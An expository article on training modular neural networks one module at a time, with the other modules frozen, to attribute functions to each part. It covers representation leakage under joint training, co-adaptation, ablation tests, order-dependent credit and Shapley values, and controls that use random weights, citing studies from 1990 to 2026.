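# Training modular neural networks in frozen phases to attribute function to each part

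## What it means to train a modular network in frozen phases

A modular neural network is made of named parts, or modules, each with its own parameters and a defined input and output. Training one in frozen phases means updating a single module, or a chosen group of modules, while all the others stay fixed, and then moving on to the next. Some researchers do this to save computing time, and some to protect what a network can already do. Others do it for attribution, which means justifying a claim that a given module performs, or is responsible for, a given function. If only one module could change while the network acquired an ability, that module is the obvious place to look for it.

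The practice has no founder and no settled name. Researchers call it sequential, staged, module-wise or phase-wise training, and sometimes use the same term for different things. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the wider field, defines modularity as a correspondence between the strongly interconnected components of a system and the functions they perform. By this definition, labelling some layers "perception" is not enough to make them a module.

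### A network with two modules

The smallest useful case is y = f(g(x)). The perception module g turns a raw input x into a short description, and the decision module f turns that description into an answer y. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) presents networks of this form. In one of them, x is a knee x-ray, and g estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. f then converts those ten numbers into a grade of arthritis severity, so the x-ray influences the grade only through them.

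The interface between two modules is the set of values that one passes to the other. *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules* (Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera, 2021) calls for interfaces to follow a shared specification and separates two kinds of constraint. A hard constraint fixes the range of the values, for instance by squashing each value into the interval from 0 to 1, and it holds by construction. A soft constraint concerns what the values should mean, and a training signal can usually only encourage it. Most of the difficulty in attributing function to modules comes from soft constraints.

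Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, such as the squared difference between them. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the loss towards the input, multiplying rates of change along the way. The optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to update the parameters. The simplest optimiser subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, but most optimisers in use also keep running averages and counters for each parameter, which are called the optimiser state. ModularML's *Training Phases*, a documentation page for a software library, describes the usual training loop as going through the data in batches, computing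 the loss, backpropagating, stepping the optimiser and repeating.

A toy case shows what this loop does to two modules. Let each be a single multiplication, g(x) = a·x and f(c) = b·c, with a = 0.5 and b = 3. The input is 2, the correct interface value is 1 and the wanted output is 5. The network computes g(2) = 1, which is right, and f(1) = 3, which is too low. So g has nothing to correct. The squared error is L = (3 − 5)² = 4, and the gradients are

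∂L/∂b = 2(y − 5)·a·x = −4

∂L/∂a = 2(y − 5)·b·x = −24

The larger correction falls on g. Joint training, also known as end-to-end training, updates all modules at once from a shared loss, so it applies both corrections. A frozen phase is a stretch of training in which only one module, or one chosen group, changes and all other parameters stay fixed. With an optimiser that subtracts one hundredth of each gradient, the two procedures end in different places:

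| | a (in g) | b (in f) | Interface | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| After one joint step | 0.74 | 3.04 | 1.48 | 4.50 |
| After joint training | 0.82 | 3.06 | 1.63 | 5 |
| After training f with g frozen | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Both finished networks produce the right answer, so the output alone doesn't show that the interface value after joint training is 1.63 when it should be 1. The value is wrong because g has absorbed a correction that belonged in f. This is a small example of representation leakage, in which one module learns or encodes what another was meant to handle. A second loss on the interface would pull g back towards 1, and Koh and colleagues include one in their joint scheme.

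Frozen modules still take part in the computation. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the frozen blocks of a network still process every input and pass gradients back to earlier parts that are training. In a network f(g(x)), freezing g therefore affects training differently from freezing f. If g is frozen, the gradients can stop at the interface between the two modules, since nothing before it will change. If f is frozen while g trains, gradients must pass back through f, and g learns whatever suits f as it is.

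### Two phases, step by step

Koh and colleagues use the name "sequential" for the following schedule, which is the plainest example of training in frozen phases.

1. Collect examples with three parts: an input x, a label c for the interface and a label y for the answer.
2. Train g alone to minimise the loss between g(x) and c. The module f plays no part and need not exist yet.
3. Freeze g, run it over the training inputs and store its outputs, ĉ = g(x).
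4. Train f alone to minimise the loss between f(ĉ) and y.
5. Evaluate both modules on examples that neither phase used.

The last step should produce more than one measurement. Koh and colleagues distinguish concept accuracy, which compares g(x) with c, from task accuracy, which compares f(g(x)) with y. One can also give f the true labels c instead of g's estimates ĉ. If the answer is wrong with ĉ and right with c, the error came from g. This diagnosis is possible because the interface has a stated meaning and g learned only from labels for that meaning.

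In this schedule, only f can adapt to the other module. If g tends to miss small bone spurs, f can learn to put more weight on the other features, but g cannot adjust its estimates to suit f. g has to be trained first because its output is the input to f. The data for step 1 can be hard to get, since Castillo-Bolado and colleagues observe that a separate data set for every module, with inputs paired to expected outputs, rarely exists.

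*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) applies the same two-part design to robots that move among people. A perception module estimates the state of the robot's surroundings, and a policy module chooses its movements. The paper compares three training regimes. In joint training, a weighted sum of the perception and navigation losses updates both modules, and perception may come to favour the people who matter most for the route. The "modular" regime places a stop-gradient between the modules, which passes perception's estimates forward to the policy but blocks the navigation signal from travelling back, so perception learns only from its own labels. In the "policy-only" regime, perception is pretrained for about 20 hours and then frozen while the policy learns, so this regime needs the least computation. It is also the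 only one with a frozen phase in the strict sense. In the modular regime both modules keep changing, so the policy has to learn from estimates that shift during training.

Freezing happens during training, whereas ablation means removing or disabling a module after training to see what is lost. Ablation can also be applied to much smaller units, such as single weights. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained one network jointly on five arithmetic rules, including a+b, ab and a(a+b), then disabled its weights one at a time and measured how the output for each rule changed. The resulting map can show which weights matter for which rule, but it only describes the division of labour that training produced. Training in frozen phases is meant to set that division in advance, and ablation is one way to check whether it worked.

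### Three reasons to freeze

The simplest reason to freeze part of a network is to save computation. Frozen parameters need no gradients, and if they are at the input end of the network, backpropagation can stop early. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer of an image classifier during training with its own final state and found that layers near the input settle first. They therefore proposed "Freeze Training", which freezes layers one at a time, at even intervals, starting from the input. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this saved computation and also appeared to improve accuracy on new images. However, MosaicML's *Layer Freezing*, the later documentation for one implementation of the idea, reports that freezing sped up the training of a common image network on the much larger ImageNet collection by about 5 per cent but lowered accuracy by 0.5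 to 1 per cent, which the company did not consider worthwhile.

Freezing can also protect old skills. A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it learned earlier, because new updates overwrite the parameters its old abilities depend on. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) added two tasks to a model that already handled three. For each addition, it froze every parameter that an earlier task used and trained a new part with 3.9 million parameters, compared with 190.6 million in the pretrained model. This guarantees that the old tasks are preserved but, as the paper notes, not that the frozen parameters will help with the new ones. *StepX-Edge* (2026), a model that reads device screens, uses a milder version. Its main vision layers stay frozen for two stages to preserve general visual knowledge, then train at a tenth of the language model's learning rate.

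The remaining reason, and the subject from here on, is to make it possible to attribute a function to each part. *Multimodal Understanding Through Correlation Maximization and Minimization* (2023) uses a model with one component for what different kinds of input have in common and another for what is specific to each. When the researchers trained the two together to reconstruct the inputs, the model tended to use only one. Either could reconstruct the inputs well enough alone, and the loss did not reward using both. So they trained the common component first, froze it, and then trained the individual component.

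These reasons can coexist in one project, but a freeze that serves one of them may be useless for another. MosaicML advises training the whole network for at least the first tenth of training before freezing any layer. This is sensible for saving computation but too late for attribution, because joint training has by then begun to determine what each part does, and the freeze only preserves the result. The same is true of a protective freeze on a large pretrained model whose parts were all trained together. Attribution depends on the whole history of a module's updates: which losses reached it, on which data, and which other parts were being trained at the time.

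### Ancestry

Most early work on freezing aimed instead to get networks to train at all, or to train in reasonable time. In *Consonant Recognition by Modular Construction of Large Phonemic Time-Delay Neural Networks*, from the late 1980s, Waibel trained one small speech network to tell B, D and G apart and another to tell P, T and K apart. Waibel then froze their lowest layers and trained new upper layers across both, which gave 98.1 per cent correct on all six consonants. Adding four free units beside the frozen ones, as "connectionist glue", raised accuracy to 98.4 per cent, and a final round of training with everything unfrozen raised it to 98.6. A single large network trained from scratch reached 98.3 per cent and took two to three times as long. Waibel's explanation for the weaker first result applies to frozen modules generally. Training had not required either small network to learn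 features that separate its own consonants from the other group's, and once frozen it could not learn them.

That work partly inspired cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere, in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, introduced in 1990. They blamed the slowness of backpropagation in part on a "moving target problem": all units change at once, so each one has to adapt to surroundings that keep shifting. Their algorithm starts with no hidden units (units between input and output) and adds them singly. It trains each candidate to maximise

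S = Σₒ | Σₚ (Vₚ − V̄)(Eₚ,ₒ − Ēₒ) |

where Vₚ is the candidate's value on training example p, Eₚ,ₒ is the error that remains at output o, and the bars mark averages. The winning candidate joins the network, its incoming weights freeze for good, and the output weights train again. On a notoriously hard task, separating 194 points on two interlocking spirals, all 100 runs succeeded in an average of 1,700 passes through the data; the best earlier result with standard backpropagation had needed 20,000. Yet nobody assigned the units their functions. Each took on whatever error was left over, and Fahlman and Lebiere remark that a single unit can serve two purposes at different outputs. Freezing made the units permanent without making their roles clear.

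Greedy layer-wise pretraining revived the idea for deep networks. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained the first layer to model the data, froze its weights, used its outputs as data for the next layer, and so on upwards, before fine-tuning all the weights. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues investigated why this helped in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*. On handwritten digits, a deep network had an error rate of 1.2 per cent with such pretraining and 2.4 per cent without it. Pretraining each layer to predict the digit labels directly gave 2.0 per cent, possibly because a layer trained this way discards information that later layers could have used. They also trained all layers simultaneously, each on its own objective and without regard to the layers above, and this worked at least as well, so the benefit did not depend on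 freezing.

In pretraining of this kind the freeze was always temporary, and it still is in *Staged Depth Training* (2026), a method for networks that solve physical equations. Early layers stay fixed so that later ones have a stationary target, and then all the layers train together, because a permanent freeze would tie the finished network to an objective that no longer applies. The final joint stage is good practice for accuracy, but it makes the earlier freeze useless for attribution because it can redistribute functions among the layers.

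Keeping part of a network frozen can lower performance, and training in sequence can take longer. In *Be My Eye* (2026), a study of cooperating robots, the task score was 83.3 per cent with a frozen perception encoder and 100 per cent with further joint training. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) compares sequential and joint training for separating what different kinds of data share from what is private to each. Sequential training left slightly less shared information in the private part on one data set, but took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long.

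## How joint training lets one module take over another's work

In a network f(g(x)), joint training corrects both modules on the basis of one error, the error in the final answer. Write z for the interface value g(x) and y for the output f(z). For any parameter θ in g, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂f/∂z) · (∂g/∂θ)

The middle factor is the sensitivity of f to its input z at that step. The correction to g therefore depends on what f currently does with z, and no term in it represents what z is supposed to mean. Training can change g in any way that lowers the loss, including by making g do the work f was meant to learn.

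### Many divisions of labour fit the same data

Let g(x) = wx and f(z) = vz, and let the target be y = 6x. Suppose the designer wants g to double its input and f to triple the result. The squared error, averaged over the training inputs, is

L = m(vw − 6)²

where m is the average of x². The loss is zero whenever vw = 6. The pair w = 2, v = 3 achieves this, but so do w = 6, v = 1, where g does all the multiplying, and w = 1, v = 6, where f does. Extra training examples cannot separate these solutions, because every example of y = 6x fits all of them. Freezing w at 2 turns the loss into m(2v − 6)², and then the only solution is v = 3. (Freezing w at 5 would settle v just as firmly, at 1.2, so the designer needs some independent reason to think that 2 is right.)

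If both numbers train together, their starting values decide where they end up. The gradients are

∂L/∂w = 2m(vw − 6)v

∂L/∂v = 2m(vw − 6)w

With very small steps, w² and v² both change at the rate −4m(vw − 6)vw, so w² − v² keeps its starting value throughout training. If training starts from w = 2 and v = 1, with g already correct as in the earlier toy case, the difference is 3 and training ends at about w = 2.77 and v = 2.16. To end at w = 2 and v = 3, training would have to start from values with w² − v² = −5, and choosing those values requires already knowing the intended solution.

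The same freedom exists in larger networks. Insert any invertible map T after g and its inverse before f, and the output stays the same:

f(T⁻¹(T(g(x)))) = f(g(x))

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys which of these changes a network can make just by altering its weights. Between two purely linear layers, T can be any invertible matrix of the right size. Nonlinear functions between the layers narrow the choice. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, T can rescale each unit by a positive number. With tanh, which squashes values into the range from −1 to 1, T can change each unit's sign. In both cases, T can also reorder the units. These limits apply to a single pair of adjacent layers, but a module with several layers of its own can often learn a more complicated T.

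If T only reorders the interface values or changes their units, the change is harmless, because anyone who works out T can read them as before. But if f is invertible, T can be f, so the new g computes the original f(g(x)) and the new f just copies its input. This is the most complete form of representation leakage, and it happens at w = 6, v = 1. If f is not invertible, as when it reduces ten clinical features to one grade, g can also discard everything except the answer.

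*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the unintended solutions to a small task of this kind. g looks at two handwritten digits, and f has to tell from g's output whether their sum is odd. g is supposed to pass on the digits, but if it passes on only whether each one is odd, it has done part of f's arithmetic and f can still answer perfectly. With digits from 0 to 4, 64 unintended versions of g give all the right answers when f is fixed to the correct rule. When f is learned too, about 100,000 unintended pairs of g and f do. Fixing f therefore removes most of the wrong solutions, but unlike in the scalar case, it does not remove them all.

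Trained models did learn these solutions. Bortolotti and colleagues scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed items and false alarms. The models scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the answers, but none scored above 0.49 on the digits, and the one with the correct rule built in scored 0.43. The researchers also trained a model on data without pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. It scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind, so a wrong division of labour can also make a model fail on new kinds of input. In concept bottleneck models, the same freedom can appear as information leakage, where the estimates of labelled features carry information beyond what is in the labels.

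### Right answers from the wrong modules

The digit task is artificial, but *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) looked for the problem in systems promoted as interpretable. A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs a learned module for each step. To check "All the dogs are black" against a pair of photographs, the find module should mark every dog, the filter module should keep the black ones, and the count module should count both sets so the program can compare the totals. In the basic version, the modules learn only from whether the final true-or-false verdict was correct. The researchers supplied the right program for every sentence, so any fault had to lie in the modules.

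In one of the researchers' examples, the final answer is right, but the find module misses a dog because it performs the filter module's function as well as its own. To see how common this was, experts drew the correct boxes for each module's output on 536 examples, and the researchers compared them with the modules' choices. The highest possible F1 was 0.89 because the modules could only choose among boxes proposed by an object detector.

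| Version | Accuracy of verdicts | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count is a flexible network that sees image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count is a plain sum with no parameters | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count is a small network that sees no image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| As above, with find and filter pretrained on labelled objects and irrelevant words hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had by far the worst modules. A count module that sees the image can learn to do the finding and filtering itself, so the modules below it get little useful correction. If the count module only sums the marks those modules produce, its answer is right only when the marks are right, so the error has to go back to the modules that made them.

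Leakage also came in through the inputs, because modern language encoders mix information from the whole sentence into the representation of each word. In one case the find module should have selected llamas but selected nothing, presumably because the representation of "llamas" also carried the word "eating" and no llama in the picture was eating. Hiding the other words fixed this. A missing module has a similar effect. If a program for finding the longest touchdown in a match report has no step for picking the maximum, find has to return only the longest touchdown instead of all of them.

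Module outputs on the text task improved when the researchers added a training signal for some of those outputs. An error measure on 215 hand-labelled questions fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score on the answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. It is less clear whether better modules improve generalisation. On text, the extra signal raised the score on question types absent from training from 32.3 to 78.3, but on images the network with the worst modules tended to generalise best. Subramanian and colleagues did not test freezing, so their results show that the problem exists and that supervision helps, but not how much freezing would add.

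### Modules that work only together

In co-adaptation, a related problem, modules adjust to each other's particular weights so that neither works as intended alone. For example, the network with w = 6, v = 1 and the network with w = 2, v = 3 both correctly return 6x, but combining g from the first with f from the second returns 18x.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, found co-adaptation between neighbouring layers of an image classifier. They trained an eight-layer network on 500 kinds of object, froze its first few layers, reset the rest to random values and trained those again on the same images. Accuracy recovered fully when they froze only layer 1 or layers 1 and 2, but it suffered when the last frozen layer was any of 3 to 6, most of all 4 and 5. The original network had upper layers that worked well with the frozen features,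 but training could not find them again while the lower layers were frozen. When all the layers were trained, the loss of accuracy disappeared. Training in frozen phases carries the same risk, because freezing part of a jointly trained network can preserve features that only the layers originally trained with them could use well.

A module can also look specialised and still depend on its neighbours. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a 512-unit layer of an image classifier into four modules and trained the whole classifier at once. For each image, only the module with the strongest response stayed active and received the task gradient in that layer. Two extra loss terms encouraged a decisive choice of module for each image and even use of the modules across images. A control version used the same loss terms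 but kept all four modules active during training.

In the control, modules still came to prefer particular kinds of object. But each had learned with the other three contributing to every answer, and it did not work reliably when the researchers switched the others off. The modules trained one at a time did work alone, and their network reached 57.84 per cent accuracy on 100 kinds of object, against 58.77 per cent for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the choice of module and the object was also much higher, at 0.649 against 0.036 (the maximum for four modules is about 1.39).

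The ablation results are less clear-cut. In the second hidden layer, disabling a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. Dividing an ordinary network's layer into four arbitrary blocks and disabling those produced nearly the same gap, 10.6 points. The method produced a clearly larger gap only in the third layer, 18.2 points against 6.8 for the ordinary network. A module can therefore matter more for some inputs than for others even if training didn't make it a specialist, so ablation results need to be compared with those from an ordinary network.

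### Modules that hold each other back

Joint training can also fail to teach any of the modules. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) built chains of small modules, each with 94 weights. Each module has to reproduce one of ten codes after passing it through four units, which a single module learns easily. Training effort rose about tenfold with each added module, up to four. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not solved the task after a billion gradient computations.

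The correction that reaches a module has passed back through every later module, so it is close to random while those modules are. Stacking the same modules on top of a standard digit classifier also harmed its learning. Alone, the classifier reached about 99.3 per cent accuracy. With two modules on top, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, the network learned nothing. Starting the classifier with well-trained filters did not solve the problem.

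These chains are an extreme case, and Glasmachers calls the examples "somewhat contrived". Their design probably accounts for part of the failure. Each squeezing unit multiplies the signal passing back through it by at most a quarter, so a long chain weakens the signal badly, whatever the modules are supposed to do. The chains also test how hard training is, and provide little evidence about which module ends up doing what.

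Glasmachers's other experiment is closer to a real division of labour. A simulated robot has to plan five moves ahead on a small grid. One module learns to predict what each move does, and another chooses the moves. They depend on each other, since good choices need good predictions, and the predictor only learns about places that the chosen moves reach. Joint training succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal. Both modules learned well when the predictor was trained first, on random moves, and the chooser was then trained with the finished predictor. This order solves the problem on this grid, although random moves would be a slow way to explore a larger world.

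### Experts without clear functions

In the cases so far, someone had decided in advance what each module should do. In many other networks, the designers assign no roles and hope that joint training will divide the work sensibly. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether it does, using about 20,000 small models on artificial tasks. Each task mixed between 2 and 32 rules, such as different weighted sums of two numbers. Every example indicated which rule applied, and each modular network had as many modules as its task had rules.

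Joint training often left some modules idle while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. The network usually performed best when the researchers themselves assigned one module to each rule, especially with many rules. In the scalar example all the divisions were equally good, but here joint training did not find the one-module-per-rule division even though it would have lowered the loss.

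A mixture-of-experts language model has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied Command A+, a full-scale model with 218 billion parameters that uses 8 of its 128 routed experts per token. From the router's behaviour, they picked six families of 16 experts that seemed to specialise in a language or skill. They recorded each family's supposed role before disabling any experts.

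They then disabled one family at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted each kind of text. To count as a module, a family had to meet two conditions. Disabling it had to worsen predictions on its own kind of text more than disabling random sets of 16 experts did, and worsen predictions on any other kind in the same group (languages or skills) by no more than a third as much. A stricter version of the rule also allowed for statistical uncertainty.

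| Family | Damage to own kind | Threshold from random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
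| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Every family of experts except general reasoning mattered for its supposed role, but most also mattered for something else. The mathematics experts looked separate when the model was tested on predicting worked solutions, but when it had to solve problems, disabling them also hurt general reasoning. That comparison rests on only 25 mathematics problems and 80 general ones. Spanish passed on one collection of texts and was borderline on another. The Arabic result held up throughout, including in a repeat at full numerical precision.

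The main result of one module in six depends on the stricter rule; under the rule fixed in advance, three qualify. The result also comes from a single model, and the researchers could not check for false positives because they had no model known to lack modules. Nobody had assigned functions to these experts, so the test cannot show that one took over another's assigned work. It does show that a division into experts can differ greatly from a division into functions, and that the router's choices can be a misleading guide to what each expert does. Disabling up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

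### When joint training does divide the work

Joint training risks leakage, but some jointly trained networks avoid it, and one reason is that the task can leave no room for it. Bortolotti and colleagues first trained models to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd, and also trained models to predict the sum itself. They proved that the second task has no unintended solutions, apart from relabelling the digits in a way that f undoes. A concept bottleneck model trained on this task without digit labels scored 0.99 on the digits and 1.00 on the rule for combining them. The same kind of architecture had failed on odd and even sums, so the difference came from how much information the answers gave about the interface.

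Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, varied the network and its environment more systematically. Each of two modules saw one digit, and they needed to exchange about one bit of information to solve the task. Even with only about a tenth of the possible connections between them, the modules specialised little, and specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections were left. Specialisation was stronger when each module had its own input, when modules were small and when their outputs had to pass through a narrow bottleneck. It was weaker when the two digits tended to be the same, since a module could then learn about the other's digit from its own. These are toy networks, but the pattern makes sense, because a module is less likely to take over another's work if it lacks the information or the capacity to do it.

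An extra constraint during training can have the same effect in a large model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained all the parts of a 14-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts language model together, on a trillion tokens. In an ordinary model of this type, each token can go to any expert, and experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation. EMO's router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document has to use that pool. Since a document usually keeps to one subject, experts that are often used together come to specialise in the same subject, such as mathematics or code.

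Wang and colleagues tested this by removing experts. When they kept only the quarter most relevant to each subject, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. When they kept an eighth, the drops were 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO was about as good as the ordinary model overall, though a little worse on some tests, including school mathematics, where it scored 12.0 per cent against 13.9. The constraint did not determine which experts would handle which subject, so the researchers had to find the relevant ones afterwards by running sample questions through the router.

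## What a frozen phase shows about a module's function

Suppose a network answers 60 per cent of a set of test questions correctly. Module k is then trained while everything else stays frozen, and the score rises to 75 per cent. The argument for crediting k with the extra 15 points has three premises.

1. The score depends only on the network's parameters and on the test.
2. Only k's parameters changed during the phase.
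3. The test used the same examples and the same scoring before and after.

It follows that k's new parameters caused the change in score, given the parameters of the other modules. Write A(θₖ, θᵣ) for the score with parameters θₖ in module k and θᵣ in the rest. If training turns θₖ into θₖ′, the credit due to k is

A(θₖ′, θᵣ) − A(θₖ, θᵣ)

Since θᵣ is the same in both terms, it cannot account for the difference. But this attribution holds only for that value of θᵣ. In the scalar example, f learned to multiply by 1.2 beside a frozen w of 5. If w were 2 instead, the combined output would be 2.4x rather than 6x.

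In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about stages of training, namely how the finished model would behave if the updates from one stage had never happened. The last stage is easy to assess, because the model without it is the copy saved just before it began. Leaving out an earlier stage would have changed the training that followed, so that later training has to be rerun without it. Zhang and colleagues did this to check an estimate that needs less computation, which traces the effect of each update through the rest of training. The estimates correlated with the retraining results at about 0.95 on average for handwritten digits, but at only 0.55 to 0.84 for photographs of faces. The bound they prove on the estimate's error grows exponentially with the number of updates since the stage began, so early stages are the hardest to assess.

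In a frozen phase, training updates only one module, so the effect of the phase is the effect of changing that module. But if that module trains first and the others then train on its outputs, the gain during its phase is not its contribution to the finished network.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Module k does perception" can mean several things, and the freeze supports them to different degrees.

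| Claim | What the freeze establishes | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: k's parameters hold the new learning | The whole claim | None, though restoring k's old parameters should remove the gain |
| Dependence: the system needs k | Nothing directly | Disable k, with and without retraining the rest |
| Function: k does the job it is named after | Only that no other module changed while k learned | Compare k's outputs with independent labels for the job, then alter them and check that the answers change as they should |

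The scalar network with w frozen at 5 shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. All the new learning is in f, and the network needs f, because setting v to zero makes every answer zero. But f does not do the job the designer gave it, which is to triple its input.

Disabling module k in the finished network shows whether that network depends on it. Retraining the other modules without k shows whether the task requires such a module at all, since a network that fails when k is disabled may still learn to do the task without it. If disabling k does no damage, that does not prove k was unused, because another part of the network may do the same work.

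Claims about function are the easiest to get wrong because researchers often measure something else. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal values while the network stays fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns against treating a successful probe as proof that the network computes the property, since the probe shows only that the information is present in those values. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers using the standard statistics of the time found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper similarly shows that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews with better-than-trivial accuracy from a language model with random weights.

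### Credit depends on the order of training

Suppose a network scores 50 with neither of its two modules trained, 70 with either one trained alone and 80 with both. The module trained first gets credit for 20 points and the other for 10. Reversing the order swaps the credits, although the modules are equally useful.

The effect can be more extreme. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) considers the product x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with each variable changing from 0 to 1 in turn. The product stays at 0 until the last variable changes, so that variable gets all the credit. Similarly, in a chain of modules, a good perception module may add nothing to the final score while the decision module after it still has random weights.

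One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the gain from adding each contributor over every possible order of adding them. In the two-module example it gives each module 15 points, and in the product it gives each variable a third. The shares always add up to the total, and a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing (*Why did the distribution change?*, 2021). The calculation may need a score for every combination of modules, so each extra module can double the number of scores. Two modules need up to four scores, and ten need up to 1,024.

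When modules train in frozen phases, the second adapts to the first, so the final score can depend on the training order. Training both modules might give a score of 80 in one order and 76 in the other, but the calculation requires a single score for "both trained". Researchers can get one by taking the finished network and restoring the starting parameters of one module at a time, then of both. This requires no retraining, but it tests some modules with partners they never trained with. Alternatively, researchers can train in both orders and publish all the scores. The problem is smaller when a module learns only from its own labels, as the perception module does in the sequential schedule of Koh and colleagues, because its parameters are then the same whichever module trains first.

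### The frozen part may already do the work

A network's architecture can make information easy to use before any training. So if a decision module learns quickly on top of a frozen perception module, the perception module's earlier training may not be the reason.

In *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an encoder's performance comes from its architecture rather than its training. Their data came from time projection chambers, detectors that record the three-dimensional tracks of charged particles through a gas. An encoder turned each event into 512 numbers, and a probe used those numbers to identify the particle or count the tracks. The researchers compared the scores from always guessing the most common class, from a probe on an encoder with random weights, and from a probe on a trained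 encoder. The scores were macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

The random encoder added more to the score than training did in all 16 comparisons with linear probes and in 14 of 16 with a more flexible probe. On one task with three kinds of decay, the simpler of two encoder designs scored 0.998 with random weights, so training could add almost nothing.

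The count of 16 out of 16 linear comparisons depends partly on the measure, and by accuracy it falls to 14. Always guessing the same class gives a very low macro-F1, so even random guessing would look like an improvement. On the task of telling three tracks from four, the larger encoder raised macro-F1 from 0.34 to 0.51 with random weights and to 0.63 after training. The corresponding accuracies were 51.7, 52.1 and 62.7 per cent, so the random encoder contributed almost nothing. The encoders had also trained on simpler tasks than the test tasks, sometimes with data from the other detector, and training on the test task itself might have added more. Even so, looking only at the trained encoders would have greatly overstated the effect of training.

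A frozen part with random weights can even carry out steps that the task requires. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes transformers in which training changed only the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final numbers into an answer. The layers between them stayed random. These networks reached perfect accuracy on all four test tasks, one of which was addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The trained layers handle one position in the sequence at a time, so the random layers combined the two numbers being added. A network can therefore store what it learned in one part and carry out some of the computation in another.

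The remedy is to repeat the phase with a randomly initialised copy of the frozen part and attribute only the difference in score to the part's earlier training. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, applies a formal threshold. For each equation, a result counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of results from five untrained networks and a set of networks trained on other equations. Shuffling the data was not an adequate substitute, because it destroyed the smoothness that even untrained networks have and so let every concept pass easily. In a modular network, the control can be limited to randomising the weights of one frozen module.

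A frozen part can also outperform this control. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) took one layer from Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained on text, and froze it inside a network that learned to move cubes with a simulated robot arm. The network succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on average, compared with about 1 per cent when the frozen layer had random weights. The difference is large, but the average comes from only three runs, two of which peaked at 96 and 88 per cent while the other fell to zero.

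### The trainable module may do all the work

A trainable module may learn the whole task without using the frozen module's output if it is large enough and receives the raw input. The new learning is still in the trainable module, but calling it a "decision" module is wrong, because it also does perception. In the experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, the count module that received image features could have done the same under joint training.

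The most direct test is to train the module without the frozen part. Bektursun ran a version of this test on bit-string tasks. The main network had 113,000 trainable parameters around six frozen Gemma layers, and the control was a 6.36-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch. One task was associative recall, in which the network sees a list of items, is given one of them and has to return the next. On long lists the control got 44 per cent of bits wrong, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the network with the frozen layers got 5 per cent wrong. On some other tasks, including copying, the control did as well or better. The frozen layers therefore helped with recall in this set-up, but the network's good copying is not evidence that they helped with that task.

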